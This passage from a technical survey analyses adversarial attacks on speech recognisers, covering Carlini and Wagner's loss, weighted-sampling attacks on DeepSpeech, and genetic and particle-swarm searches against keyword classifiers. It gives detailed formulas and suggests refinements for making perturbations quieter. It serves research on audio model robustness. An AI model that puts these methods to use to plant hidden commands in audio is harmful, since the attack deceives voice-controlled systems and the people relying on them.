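Silence was the easiest target. The basic attack already works when the target is an empty phrase, and Carlini and Wagner improved it slightly by accepting any mixture of blanks and spaces. They could remove any of the phrases from the transcript with a perturbation below −45 dB.

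This result also helps explain why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long sentence contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep those that fit the target. In a short sentence, the perturbation has to add sounds that the recording lacks. The music result fits this explanation, since a clip without speech has no letters for the attacker to reuse.

### A loss that stops when it has won

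The average of −31 dB includes unnecessary perturbation, because the CTC loss keeps improving characters that are already correct. In Carlini and Wagner's example, the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the X has to change, but making the A more certain also lowers the CTC loss, so the optimiser uses some of the perturbation for that. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* also says that the CTC loss adds distortion to stretches of audio that already fool the model, while other stretches still need work.

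A toy problem shows how much this can cost. Let the perturbation be a single number δ, and let the attack succeed whenever δ is at least 1. The best answer is obviously δ = 1. Take first a loss that drops to zero as soon as the attack succeeds:

$$\delta^2 + c \cdot \max(0,\; 1-\delta)$$

Below δ = 1, the slope of this sum is $2\delta - c$. If $c$ is less than 2, the slope reaches zero at δ = $c/2$, so the optimiser stops there and the attack fails. If $c$ is 2 or more, the sum keeps falling until δ = 1. Beyond that, only the $\delta^2$ term is left, and it rises, so the minimum is at exactly δ = 1 however large $c$ is.

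Now take a smooth loss that approaches zero without ever reaching it, as the CTC loss does:

$$\delta^2 + c \cdot \log\left(1 + e^{-4(\delta-1)}\right)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $\delta = 2c / (1 + e^{4(\delta-1)})$, which one can solve numerically for any $c$.

| Trade-off weight $c$ | Best δ, loss that stops | Best δ, smooth loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 (fails) | 0.74 (fails) |
| 1 | 0.5 (fails) | 1.00 |
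| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.72 |

At $c$ = 4, the smooth loss produces a perturbation 39% (2.9 dB) larger than necessary. It produces the ideal perturbation only at $c$ = 1, and an attacker who doesn't know that value in advance has to search for it. The loss that stops produces the ideal perturbation for any large enough $c$.

### The formula and its reversed sign

For audio, Carlini and Wagner applied this idea to each slice separately. Let $y$ be the network's scores for the symbols in one slice, and $t$ the symbol that the attacker wants there. The paper prints the loss for that slice as

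$$\ell(y, t) = \max\left(y_t - \max_{t' \ne t} y_{t'},\; 0\right)$$

The sign is the wrong way round. Suppose the attacker wants a D, and the network gives 0.3 to D and 0.6 to X. The printed formula gives max(0.3 − 0.6, 0) = 0, as if there were nothing left to do. If D then wins with 0.7 against 0.2, the formula gives 0.5, and an optimiser trying to lower that would push D back down. The formula that matches the explanation in the text is

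$$\ell(y, t) = \max\left(\max_{t' \ne t} y_{t'} - y_t,\; 0\right)$$

This gives 0.3 while X leads and 0 once D has won. The image paper has the same loss with the terms in the correct order and reports that it was the most effective one, so the reversal is almost certainly a slip in the write-up. The version that Carlini and Wagner published in the IEEE workshop proceedings still contains the reversal. The formula for targeting silence has the same fault, because it is positive when the blank or the space is winning. Anyone who implements the attack from the paper alone has to swap the terms in both formulas.

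### Fixing the alignment and weighting the characters

The new loss needs to know which symbol the attacker wants in each slice, but many alignments give the same phrase. Trying all of them is out of the question, so the attack runs in two stages. It first runs the ordinary attack with the CTC loss and gets an altered recording that works. From this it reads off the most probable symbol in every slice, and it keeps that sequence, $\pi$, as the alignment. The second stage starts from the perturbation it already has and minimises

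$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \sum_i c_i \cdot \ell\left(f(x+\delta)^i,\, \pi_i\right) \quad \text{such that} \quad dB_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

where $f(x+\delta)^i$ stands for the network's scores in slice $i$. The alignment from the first stage is one that can be reached, but nothing guarantees that it is the cheapest one.

Each slice now has its own weight $c_i$. Some characters are harder to produce than others, and a single weight large enough for the hardest would be larger than the others need. This would do no harm in the toy problem, where we assume that the optimiser finds the exact minimum, because the loss that stops gives the same answer for every large $c$. But the image experiments used such a loss, and the changes still grew as $c$ rose above 1. Real gradient descent takes finite steps over a much rougher surface, and with a large weight it moves quickly towards the target first and reduces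 the size of the perturbation only afterwards. Even in the toy problem, plain gradient descent with a step factor of 0.1 and $c$ = 10 jumps from just below δ = 1 to about 1.8. Using smaller weights where they suffice keeps such jumps small. Carlini and Wagner do not give a rule for choosing the weights.

With the refined loss, the average perturbation fell from −31 to −38 dB, more than halving its peak amplitude. In their image work, the choice of loss had changed the distortion by a factor of three or more, so the improvement on audio is smaller but still considerable.

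The new examples have smaller perturbations but reliably fool only a greedy decoder. Against beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match it. This is because the loss reaches zero as soon as the wanted symbol leads in each slice by any margin, which is all that greedy decoding requires. In the two-slice example, an attacker aiming for an empty text would have a loss of zero, yet beam search would still output "a". The CTC loss pushes confidence beyond that point, which is unnecessary against a greedy decoder but useful against beam search. The −38 dB therefore reflects both an easier task and a better loss, and Carlini and Wagner's figures do not separate the two effects.

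### Changing fewer samples

Liu and colleagues worked on two remaining limitations of the refined attack, its long running time and its dependence on greedy decoding. Their first version, *Towards Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack*, appeared in early 2019. The final version is *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2020). In both, they attack DeepSpeech with full knowledge of the model and use the same 100 Common Voice clips.

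Their first change is to alter only some of the samples, chosen at random, and leave the rest exactly as they were. The network combines information from many neighbouring samples, so changes to some of them can make up for the ones that stay fixed. The main purpose was to make the examples sturdier against noise, which this did to some extent. The 2019 version tested how far one can go. With cosine distance as the size term, which is 1 minus the correlation between the altered recording and the original, the results were:

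| Share of samples altered | Success rate | Mean relative peak level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | −27.4 dB |
| 15% | 100% | −36.0 dB |
| 30% | 100% | −42.5 dB |

Altering fewer samples made the attack less reliable and the peaks higher. The 15 dB gap between the top and bottom rows overstates the difference in energy, because the perturbation in the top row alters only a sixth as many samples. If the altered samples are similarly distributed in size, the smaller number of samples accounts for nearly 8 dB of the gap, so the sparse perturbation has perhaps 7 dB more energy.

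Results for three fixed targets in the same paper suggest that phrase length can matter more than Carlini and Wagner's 0.1 dB per character. With 30% of the samples altered, an 11-character target reached −41.8 dB, a 24-character target −39.9 dB, and a 29-character target −35.8 dB, an increase of about 0.3 dB per character from the shortest to the longest. With only three phrases, the particular words could easily account for the difference.

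The 2019 version also describes an attack that changes only the pause at the start of a clip. It is meant to produce a transcript with an added phrase followed by the speaker's actual words. This worked on DeepSpeech for 85% of the clips, mostly with perturbations below −40 dB. When the group tried the same combined targets with Carlini and Wagner's method, the two phrases often merged.

### Weighting the samples that still matter

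The second change concerns speed. Liu and colleagues measured how much of the running time the attack spent at each Levenshtein distance from the target transcript. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the current transcript into the target. Going from three wrong characters to two took 7.5% of the time, from two to one 15.4%, and from one to none 32.2%. Correcting the last three characters therefore took more than half of the running time, even though most of the recording needed no further change by then.

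So the program compares the transcript with the target, finds the characters that still differ, and traces them back to the stretches of audio that produced them. It then multiplies the perturbation in those stretches by a weight $\omega$, which the group set to 1.2:

$$\ell_{\text{model}}\left(f(x + \alpha \cdot \delta),\, t\right) + c \cdot \ell_{\text{metric}}(x,\, x+\delta), \qquad \alpha_i = \begin{cases} \omega & \text{in the stretches that still matter} \\ 1 & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

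Here $\ell_{\text{model}}$ is the CTC loss and $\ell_{\text{metric}}$ is the size term. The constant $c$ multiplies the size term, so a larger $c$ makes the perturbation quieter, the reverse of its effect in Carlini and Wagner's formula. Each update moves the perturbation by a fixed step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, so the weight makes the steps 20% larger where the transcript is still wrong. Once the attack has succeeded, the program multiplies the step size by 0.8 every 50 steps, which makes it less likely to overshoot.

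This serves a similar purpose to Carlini and Wagner's weights for individual characters, but it doesn't need a successful example to start from. The program can update the stretches at any time as the alignment changes. Since the method keeps the CTC loss, which counts all alignments, the results also work against beam search, the decoder that Liu and colleagues used in their tests.

### A size term that penalises roughness

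The final version added a new size term based on total variation denoising, a method for removing noise from signals:

$$\ell_{\text{metric}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \delta_i^2 \;+\; \gamma \sum_{j} \left| (x_{j+1} + \delta_{j+1}) - (x_j + \delta_j) \right|$$

The first part is the squared norm divided by the number of samples $n$. The second part adds up the differences between neighbouring samples of the altered recording, so it grows when the waveform is jagged. In a silent stretch of 1,000 samples, a hiss that alternates between +100 and −100 adds almost 200,000 to that sum, while a slow swell that rises to 100 and falls back adds 200. The second part therefore steers the optimiser away from harsh, rapidly changing noise, which no measure in the last section could distinguish from a hum of the same size.

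The group set $c$ to 0.001 and $\gamma$ to 10. With those values the printed formula looks unbalanced, because only the first sum is an average. If neighbouring samples differ by 100 units on average, one second of audio adds 1.6 million to the second sum, or 16,000 after multiplying by both constants, which is far larger than a CTC loss of a few hundred. The group advises keeping the two terms at the same order of magnitude, so the program probably averages the second sum too, or uses a different scale for the audio.

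Liu and colleagues compared this term with three simpler ones, altering 75% of the samples each time and tuning $c$ separately for each:

| Size term | SNR | Relative peak level | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm plus total variation | 31.9 dB | −46.9 dB | 100% |
| Euclidean distance | 30.2 dB | −44.9 dB | 100% |
| Cosine distance | 30.1 dB | −44.6 dB | 98% |
| Maximum norm | 29.2 dB | −44.6 dB | 97% |

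The new term does best on every measure, but only by about 2 dB. The group says the difference is clearer to the ear than in the numbers and refers readers to its sound samples, but it reports no listening test. The differences among the other three terms are too small to mean much. Cosine distance did slightly better than the plain distance between the waveforms in the 2019 version but does slightly worse here. The maximum norm did worst, as expected from its tendency to oscillate, but still succeeded on 97% of the clips.

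Liu and colleagues mainly compare their attack with Carlini and Wagner's. Their attack took 251 seconds and reached −46.9 dB, while Carlini and Wagner's took about an hour and reached −38 dB. The −38 dB figure comes from the refined loss, which works reliably only against greedy decoding. Because Liu and colleagues attacked a beam-search decoder, the −31 dB figure they had used in 2019 would have been the better baseline, and it would have increased their nominal advantage from 9 dB to 16 dB.

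Hussain and colleagues, however, reached −45.3 dB without any sampling, weighting or denoising. This is within 2 dB of Liu's best result, although the target phrases were different. Much of the apparent improvement over the 2018 paper may therefore come from settings such as the step size and the way the bound shrinks. Liu and colleagues also stopped after 500 steps, where Carlini and Wagner had allowed 5,000, and this could explain most of the fourteenfold reduction in time. Weighting the last few characters may be the reason 500 steps are enough, but showing that would require running the original attack for 500 steps with the same step sizes, and neither version reports such a test.

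## Evolving perturbations against a single-word classifier

The attacks in the last section compute gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the model. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a single-word classifier using only the probability it gave to each label. They submitted altered clips and used these probabilities to decide which alterations to keep. Their method is a genetic algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection.

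### From random noise to a wrong word

The attacker starts with a clip that the model recognises correctly, say "yes", and a target label, say "no". The program makes a population of candidates by adding random noise to copies of the clip. The noise changes only the lowest 8 bits of a random subset of the 16-bit samples, so no sample changes by more than 255 units. The model will probably still label all the candidates "yes", but the probability of "no" will differ slightly between them.

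Each generation then follows the same steps:

1. The program submits every candidate to the model and records the probability of the target label. This probability is the candidate's fitness.
2. If the model now labels the fittest candidate "no", the program returns that clip and stops.
3. Otherwise, the program draws pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates.
4. Crossover mixes each pair into one child.
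5. Mutation adds random noise to the children with a very small probability, and the children replace the old population.

The attack succeeds whenever the target label has the highest probability, even if that probability is low. With twelve labels, anything above one in twelve could be enough if the other labels split the rest evenly. If the target is "no", for example, a clip given 40% for "no" and 39% for "yes" counts as a full success.

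Alzantot and colleagues do not say how crossover mixes two clips. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which adapted the algorithm to images a few months later, takes each value at random from one parent or the other. Suppose the same method is used on audio, and the noise on four neighbouring samples is +40, 0, −12 and +90 in one parent and 0, −75, +33 and +8 in the other. A child might get +40, −75, −12 and +8. This helps if one parent's noise weakens the evidence for "yes" and the other's adds evidence for "no". But every value in the child comes from a parent, so after the first generation only mutation can introduce new values.

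The speech paper also leaves the population size, temperature (explained below) and mutation rate to the released code, nesl's *Adversarial Speech Commands*. The code's instructions show that the user sets the noise limit and maximum number of iterations when starting the attack, but they give no values for the other three parameters.

Each candidate requires one query per generation, so over 500 generations a population of 20 needs 10,000 queries and a population of 100 needs 50,000. *GenAttack* tested different population sizes on 20 images. Larger populations needed fewer generations because they explored more widely, but *GenAttack* used six candidates to keep the number of queries down. The best size for audio could be different.

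### One selection step

The program converts fitness into odds with the softmax function. If candidate $k$ has score $s_k$, its chance of selection in each draw is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one flattens them. Take a population of four whose target probabilities are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10:

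| Score | Chance at $T$ = 1 | Chance at $T$ = 0.05 | Chance at $T$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 24.1% | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.02 | 24.4% | 11.6% | 0.03% |
| 0.05 | 25.1% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 26.4% | 57.6% | 99.3% |

At a temperature of 0.05, the program is most likely to pick the best candidate as a parent, but the other three still have a good chance. At 0.01, it picks the best candidate almost every time. The program draws the two parents independently, so it can pick the same candidate twice, in which case crossover produces a copy. This happens for 40% of the children at 0.05 and almost 99% at 0.01. At the lower temperature, the next generation consists almost entirely of copies of one clip, which differ only by their mutations. That is fine if the clip is close to success, but if further mutations don't get it there, the population has already lost other noise patterns that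 might have succeeded.

A higher temperature preserves variety but can lose progress. The algorithm as printed does not guarantee that any candidate survives unchanged. At a temperature of 0.05, there is a 20% chance that none of the four children has the best candidate as both parents. Crossover may then break up the noise pattern that made that candidate the best. *GenAttack* avoids this by always carrying the fittest candidate over to the next generation.

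The right temperature also depends on how large the scores are. A confident classifier might give "no" a probability of 0.0001 to 0.0010 at the start. Scores a hundred times smaller have the same effect as a temperature a hundred times higher, so even at $T$ = 0.01 the chances would be those in the $T$ = 1 column. Selection would then be nearly random, although the best candidate scores ten times as high as the worst.

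The fitness function in *GenAttack* avoids this problem by using logarithms:

$$F(x) = \log f(x)_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} f(x)_j$$

$f(x)_t$ is the probability of the target label, and the sum covers all the other labels. The group chose this form because it also rewards a fall in the other probabilities and avoids numerical problems. With this form, a tenfold improvement counts as much at 0.0001 as at 0.01. The group's instructions for attacking handwritten digits, reproduced on the code index ecosyste.ms, set the temperature to 0.1. A candidate with twice the odds of another is then 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times as likely to become a parent. This selection is almost as strict as in the right-hand column of the table, so most of the variety has to come from mutation.

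### The test on ten words

Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network from the TensorFlow library. The network recognised 90% of the Speech Commands clips correctly. They took 50 clips of each of the ten command words and tried to make the network classify each clip as each of the other nine words, for 4,500 attacks in all. They counted an attack as a failure if it did not succeed within 500 iterations.

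The attack succeeded 87% of the time, with nearly 600 failures. Producing an altered clip took a median of 37 seconds on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA Titan X graphics card. The group expected that more iterations or a higher noise limit would raise the success rate.

They also report 100% success for untargeted attacks, but this adds little to the targeted result. An attacker who wants any wrong word can try all nine targets and keep whichever works. If each attempt failed independently 13% of the time, all nine would fail about once in a hundred million clips. Some clips are harder than others, so the attempts are not independent, but roughly 100% success is still expected.

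*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), a study of defences, used the attack as the state of the art against audio classifiers. However, the 87% comes from one small network, and the best evidence on other networks comes from a related method. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) uses particle swarm optimisation, which also needs only the model's probabilities. It moves candidates around instead of breeding them, pulling each one towards the best position it has found so far and the best position any of them has found.

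Du and colleagues attacked 2,000 clips from the same collection, again with nine targets each. They succeeded 95.25% of the time on a TensorFlow word spotter similar to the one in the 2018 test, and between 83.6% and 90.05% of the time on six larger networks. The higher rate on the small network does not show that a swarm searches better than a genetic algorithm, because the two attacks had different limits. Du and colleagues used a noise setting of 800, which is presumably the largest change to a sample and is 10 dB above Alzantot's 255. They also ran 25 candidates for 30 steps in each of up to 300 rounds, or as many as 225,000 queries per attack.

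Some pairs of words were much easier to attack than others, and the direction mattered. Turning "yes" into "stop" could take 10 iterations, while the reverse took 160. Du and colleagues suspect that the model recognises some words more robustly than others. An average over all pairs, such as Alzantot's 87%, may therefore combine some nearly certain attacks with some that often fail. On a set of longer commands, Du and colleagues also saw a clip recognised first as "restart the phone", then as "clear notification", and finally as the target, "flashlight on".

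### Why the search never gets quieter

Carlini and Wagner's optimiser penalises the size of the perturbation at every step and lowers its bound after every success. Alzantot's algorithm has no comparable way to reduce the perturbation, because fitness is only the probability of the target word. If two candidates both give the target word "no" a probability of 0.10, they have the same fitness, even if one has ten times as much noise energy as the other.

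The noise stays small because the attacker sets an 8-bit cap before the search begins and because the program stops at the first success, before mutation can add more noise. But stopping early doesn't remove the noise that candidates carry from the first generation on, so even an attack that succeeds immediately may use more noise than it needs.

Without a size term, a longer search is also likely to end with more noise. Suppose a sample already carries a change of $a$ units, and mutation adds a random amount $n$ that is as often positive as negative. The average energy of the result is

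$$\overline{(a+n)^2} = a^2 + \overline{n^2}$$

which is always more than $a^2$. Mutation therefore tends to increase the energy until the cap stops it, and crossover only reshuffles the values that are already there. Selection could counteract this only if quieter candidates happened to have higher target probabilities.

Du and colleagues' results fit this account. Their gradient-free search also has no size term and stops at the first success. Attacks on the small network took 101 seconds on average and left a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.4 dB. Attacks on the slowest of the larger networks took 463 seconds and left only 14.0 dB. The other five networks fall in between on both measures. This is only suggestive, because a larger network also takes longer to answer each query. With access to gradients, Du and colleagues included a size term, the same squared norm that Carlini and Wagner used.

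An attacker could add a penalty to the genetic algorithm in much the same way:

$$F(x+\delta) = f(x+\delta)_t - \lambda r$$

Here $r$ is the energy of the perturbation as a share of the maximum that the cap allows, and $\lambda$ sets how much quietness counts. This is not a formula from the 2018 paper, but a small example shows what it would do. Let $\lambda$ be 0.1:

| Candidate | Target probability | Energy share | Fitness without penalty | Fitness with penalty |
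|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

At a temperature of 0.05, A is 1.5 times as likely as B to become a parent without the penalty, and B is 1.5 times as likely as A with it. The penalty therefore makes the search favour B, which is slightly further from the target but has half the noise energy.

The penalty causes trouble early in the search, when target probabilities are low. A candidate with a probability of 0.05 and an energy share of 0.8 has a fitness of −0.03. The unaltered clip, with a probability of perhaps 0.001 and no noise, has a fitness of 0.001. Selection would therefore favour the unaltered clip, and the population would drift back towards the original recording. A much smaller $\lambda$ avoids this but does little to reduce the noise. An attacker could instead introduce the penalty only after the first success.

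The program would then have to keep running after that success, and its fitness would have to stop rewarding confidence. Otherwise, raising the target probability from 0.40 to 0.55 would improve fitness more than removing all the noise, since the penalty can never exceed 0.1. Du and colleagues' objective already stops rewarding confidence, because it measures how far the target trails the strongest other label and, like the refined loss in the last section, is zero once the target leads. They used it to find a first success, but it could also show when only the perturbation's size still matters.

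A simpler option is to keep the same fitness function and lower the cap after each success, as Carlini and Wagner did with their bound. Going from 8 bits to 7 reduces the largest change from 255 units to 127, or by 6 dB. But each of these refinements takes thousands more queries, because a genetic algorithm relies on trial and error and has no gradient to show how to change every sample to make the clip quieter while keeping the target.

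In *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, Ishida and Ono (2020) show that evolution can make perturbations smaller. They also attacked a Speech Commands classifier, but made perturbation size a separate objective, measured as the change in the MFCCs. In the example they plot, the early perturbations were large and did not fool the model. After 250 generations, the model's confidence in the correct word began to fall below 0.5 while the perturbations shrank.

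### Is there a gradient through the MFCCs?

Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm partly because an attacker may lack access to the model, and partly because they held that gradient methods were not directly applicable to recognisers based on MFCCs. A gradient attack on the audio itself needs a derivative for every step, including the spectrogram and the MFCCs that the word spotter computes first. The group wrote that "these two layers are not differentiable" and that there was no efficient way to compute a gradient through them. They suggested that an attacker with full access might make the attack stronger by altering the MFCCs and then converting them back to sound.

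The mathematics doesn't support this. Let one slice have $N$ samples $x_n$, which the fading at its edges multiplies by weights $w_n$. The Fourier transform gives a complex number $X_k$ for each frequency:

$$X_k = \sum_n w_n x_n e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

The energy in band $b$ is a weighted sum of squares, $m_b = \sum_k F_{bk} |X_k|^2$, where $F_{bk}$ are the filter weights. The next step takes the logarithm, and its derivative with respect to one sample is

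$$\frac{\partial \log m_b}{\partial x_n} = \frac{2 w_n}{m_b} \sum_k F_{bk}\, \text{Re}\left(\overline{X_k}\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}\right)$$

The MFCCs are weighted sums of these logarithms, so their derivatives are the same weighted sums of this expression. The formula fails only when a band contains no energy. Software can prevent this by adding a tiny constant to the energy before taking the logarithm. The rest is sums and products, which a computer can evaluate about as quickly as the MFCCs.

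Carlini and Wagner, whose attack on DeepSpeech appeared in the same month, used this kind of gradient. They were not responding to Alzantot and colleagues, whom they do not cite. When they acknowledged that optimising through this step had proved difficult, they were referring to *Hidden Voice Commands*. The genetic attack may be slightly older than its January date, since *GenAttack* lists it as a paper from a 2017 workshop at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

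Alzantot and colleagues may have had a practical problem in mind. They point out that training a recogniser never requires a derivative of the MFCC step, because the features are a fixed input and only the weights after them change. Training software therefore does not need to provide one, and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild the step themselves. If so, the claim fairly describes the available tools but not the mathematics.

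A processing step with no useful derivative does not necessarily stop an attacker who knows the model. MP3 compression rounds values, so small changes to the input often have no effect on the output. Carlini and Wagner got past MP3 compression by calculating the gradient as if it left the audio unchanged. Many of the resulting gradient steps were probably wrong, but on average they still led to the target.

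The success of gradients on DeepSpeech doesn't show how much better they would have done on the word spotter, because neither group ran both methods on the same model. *GenAttack* compared the two methods on images, with the same maximum change per pixel. Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based attack succeeded on every image. The genetic algorithm, which used only the model's output, matched it on handwritten digits and reached 96.5% on small colour photographs.

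### When the attacker has no copy of the model

Lack of access remains a good reason to use a genetic algorithm. An attacker without the weights cannot apply the chain rule, even if the MFCC step is differentiable. The attacker could instead estimate the gradient by changing one sample at a time and measuring how the probabilities change. ZOO, an earlier attack on images, did this with two queries per input value. At that rate, one full gradient for a one-second clip would take 32,000 queries. ZOO saved queries by updating only some of the values at each step, but it still needed a median of about two million per image on the two small-image tasks. *GenAttack* needed 996 for the digits and 804 for the photographs.

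These numbers would probably be higher for audio, because a one-second clip has 16,000 samples, while a digit image has fewer than 800 pixels and a small colour photograph has about 3,000 values. On large photographs with about 268,000 values, a plain genetic algorithm needed a median of 97,493 queries. The group reduced this to 11,081, mainly by evolving a coarse pattern and enlarging it to cover the image. Alzantot and colleagues do not report query counts for speech.

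A genetic algorithm also has an advantage when a defence blocks gradients. *GenAttack* tested one on large photographs that a defence compressed as JPEGs before classification. An attacker without access to the defence cannot use Carlini and Wagner's trick of treating compression as if it changed nothing. The genetic algorithm still succeeded on 89% of the images, though with a perturbation cap three times as high as in the undefended test, while ZOO failed on all of them.

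The number of queries is still the main practical obstacle. *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022), an overview of the field, describes evolutionary attacks as strong but notes that they need many queries. The search also has to start again for every clip. *Black Box Universal Adversarial Attack*, a study of maritime radio, rules out such attacks in real time because the attacker rarely knows the message in advance and cannot run thousands of queries while someone is speaking. It instead uses a genetic algorithm beforehand to evolve one fixed noise signal that disrupts the transcription of any message.

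## Evolving perturbations for whole phrases

The genetic algorithm in the last section only had to raise one of twelve probabilities above the rest. Taori and colleagues used a similar search against DeepSpeech, which can output text of any length. They first released the attack in 2018 and published it at a workshop in 2019. For 35 of 100 recordings, the attack made DeepSpeech output exactly the randomly chosen two-word target phrase.

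### Why a phrase is harder than a word

To get a sentence transcribed as a chosen phrase, the noise has to produce every character of the phrase and remove everything else. If it got each character of a ten-character phrase right 80% of the time, and the characters were independent, the whole phrase would come out right only 11% of the time.

In DeepSpeech, the effects of different parts of a perturbation are not independent, which makes crossover less useful. One parent may carry noise that produces the first word of the target, and the other parent noise that produces the second. A child that takes half of its samples from each parent gets only part of either pattern. Because the network is recurrent, noise that helps produce one word can also change the letters of the other.

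The search space is also larger. A five-second recording has 80,000 samples, five times as many as a one-second clip. Taori and colleagues made each target phrase from two different words among the 1,000 most common in English, which allows 999,000 phrases, whereas Alzantot and colleagues had nine wrong words to target for each clip.

The search also needs a score that reacts to changes too small to alter the transcript. Taori and colleagues used the negative CTC loss for the target phrase, so higher scores are better. This lets the search rank two candidates even when DeepSpeech transcribes both as the original sentence.

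### How one generation works

The program starts with identical copies of the recording. In each generation it scores the candidates and keeps the best few as an elite set. Selection, crossover and mutation follow the same order as in the last section, but only members of the elite set can become parents.

The program again sets the selection odds with the softmax function, applied to the negative CTC loss, so a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to the probability that DeepSpeech gives the target phrase. A candidate with a loss of 45 is e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148, times as likely to become a parent as one with a loss of 50. Losses can easily differ by that much at the start of an attack, and when they do, the program almost always picks the best candidate.

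Mutation adds random noise to a random subset of the audio samples. Taori and colleagues filter the noise so that only frequencies above 7 kHz remain, because people hear these less well than lower ones. Audio with 16,000 samples per second contains frequencies up to 8 kHz, so the noise should occupy only the top eighth of the range.

The finished recording may not stay within that band. If the program filters a full-length noise signal and then adds it only at randomly chosen samples, the gaps break up the rapid oscillation and spread its energy over all frequencies. With 1% of the samples chosen, about 87% of the energy ends up below 7 kHz. The printed algorithm seems to use this order, but it is too brief to confirm this. Crossover has a similar effect if it picks individual samples from two parents at random.

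This leakage may even have helped the attack. The MFCC step spaces its filters along the mel scale, and the range above 7 kHz covers only about 5% of that scale. Strictly filtered noise would therefore affect only the top few bands, leaving the attack little to build a phrase from. Taori and colleagues say the filter made their clips more similar to the originals, but they give no results without it.

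### A mutation rate that can run away

A low mutation rate can leave the search stuck. Several mutations may help only in combination, and if they are rare, each one disappears from the population before the next arrives. A high rate adds too much random change for good patterns to survive. Taori and colleagues therefore adjust the mutation probability $p$ after every generation, in a method they call momentum mutation:

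$$p_{\text{new}} = \alpha \, p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\beta}{|\text{current score} - \text{previous score}|}$$

The scores are those of the best candidates in the new and old populations, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. When the best score hardly changes, the fraction is large and the mutation rate rises. The first term carries over part of the old rate, so a high rate lasts for several generations and mutations have time to accumulate.

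The fraction has no upper limit. If the score changes by the same amount in every generation, $p$ settles at $\beta / ((1-\alpha) \times \text{change})$. Taori and colleagues do not give their constants, but $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.001 show the pattern:

| Change in the best score per generation | Mutation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 10 |

A probability of 1 already means every sample gets new noise in every generation. Progress this slow is normal. A search that lowers the loss from 100 to 10 over 3,000 generations improves by 0.03 per generation on average, and with these constants it would mutate a third of all samples each time.

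A single generation in which the score barely changes can also keep $p$ too high for many generations. If the score changes by only 0.00001, the fraction adds 100 to $p$. Even if later generations added nothing, $p$ would take 44 generations to fall below 1 again, and until then the program would add noise to every sample of every child. If the score doesn't change at all, the formula divides by zero. The obvious fix is to cap $p$, at 0.05 for example, and carry the capped value forward.

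The absolute value causes a different problem, because the mutation rate falls just as much when the best score gets worse by 5 as when it improves by 5. The best score can get worse because the printed algorithm does not carry the best candidate over unchanged.

Taori and colleagues write that momentum mutation increased exploration at the beginning of the attack and reduced it at the end. The formula does that only if progress speeds up during the attack. Searches usually slow down near the target, and the formula then raises the mutation rate when the recording needs only a few careful changes.

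### Estimated gradients for the last two edits

The attack avoids some of this trouble by switching from breeding candidates to estimating a gradient once the best transcript is within two single-character edits of the target. It estimates the gradient by changing one sample at a time and measuring the effect on the CTC loss, much as ZOO estimated gradients for images.

Random changes work well when many different changes would help, but only a few would help when a single letter is wrong. Liu and colleagues had the same difficulty with exact gradients, spending over half of the running time correcting the last three characters.

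Estimating the full gradient takes one query per audio sample, or 80,000 queries for a five-second clip. Carlini and Wagner allowed up to 5,000 gradient steps, and an attacker would need 400 million queries to take that many steps with full estimates. Taori and colleagues instead test only 100 randomly chosen samples per generation. Over 800 generations, this also takes 80,000 queries and tests about 63% of the samples at least once.

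Most of those tests are probably wasted. If the last wrong letter depends mainly on a tenth of a second of sound, that is 1,600 of the 80,000 samples, and a random draw of 100 contains two of them on average. This attack draws from the whole recording, although the attacker can see DeepSpeech's scores for every slice and could use them to find the stretch that is still wrong, as Liu and colleagues did.

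The total cost is unclear because Taori and colleagues do not state the population size. With 100 candidates, 3,000 generations would take 300,000 queries.

### What the 35% measures

The test used the same 100 Common Voice clips as Carlini and Wagner's, with one random target for each. DeepSpeech transcribed 22 of the altered clips exactly as the target within 1,000 generations and another 13 by generation 3,000, for a total success rate of 35%. With 100 clips, the margin of error on that rate is about nine percentage points either way.

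Carlini and Wagner's attack reached a 100% success rate on the same clips, even though its targets were whole sentences, which are harder to produce. It also had exact gradients, so the comparison mostly shows how much an attacker loses without them.

After 3,000 generations, the transcripts were an average of 2.3 edits away from their targets. This average includes the successes, which count as zero, so the failures were about 3.5 edits away on average. At that distance the program is still using the genetic algorithm, so many of the failed clips ended the test outside the gradient phase. Taori and colleagues claim that the two phases together do better than either alone, but report no results for either alone.

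Their abstract begins its results with a "targeted attack similarity" of 89.25%. This is easy to mistake for a success rate. The formula is

$$1 - \frac{\text{edits between the transcript and the target}}{\text{length of the original transcript}}$$

Dividing the edit distance by the length of the original makes the result look better, because the originals are usually longer than the two-word targets. If the original had 40 characters and the target had ten, an empty transcript from DeepSpeech would be ten edits from the target, and the similarity would be 75%. In the test, an average of 2.3 edits and a similarity of 89.25% suggest originals of about 21 characters. Dividing by the length of a ten-character target instead would give a similarity of 77%.

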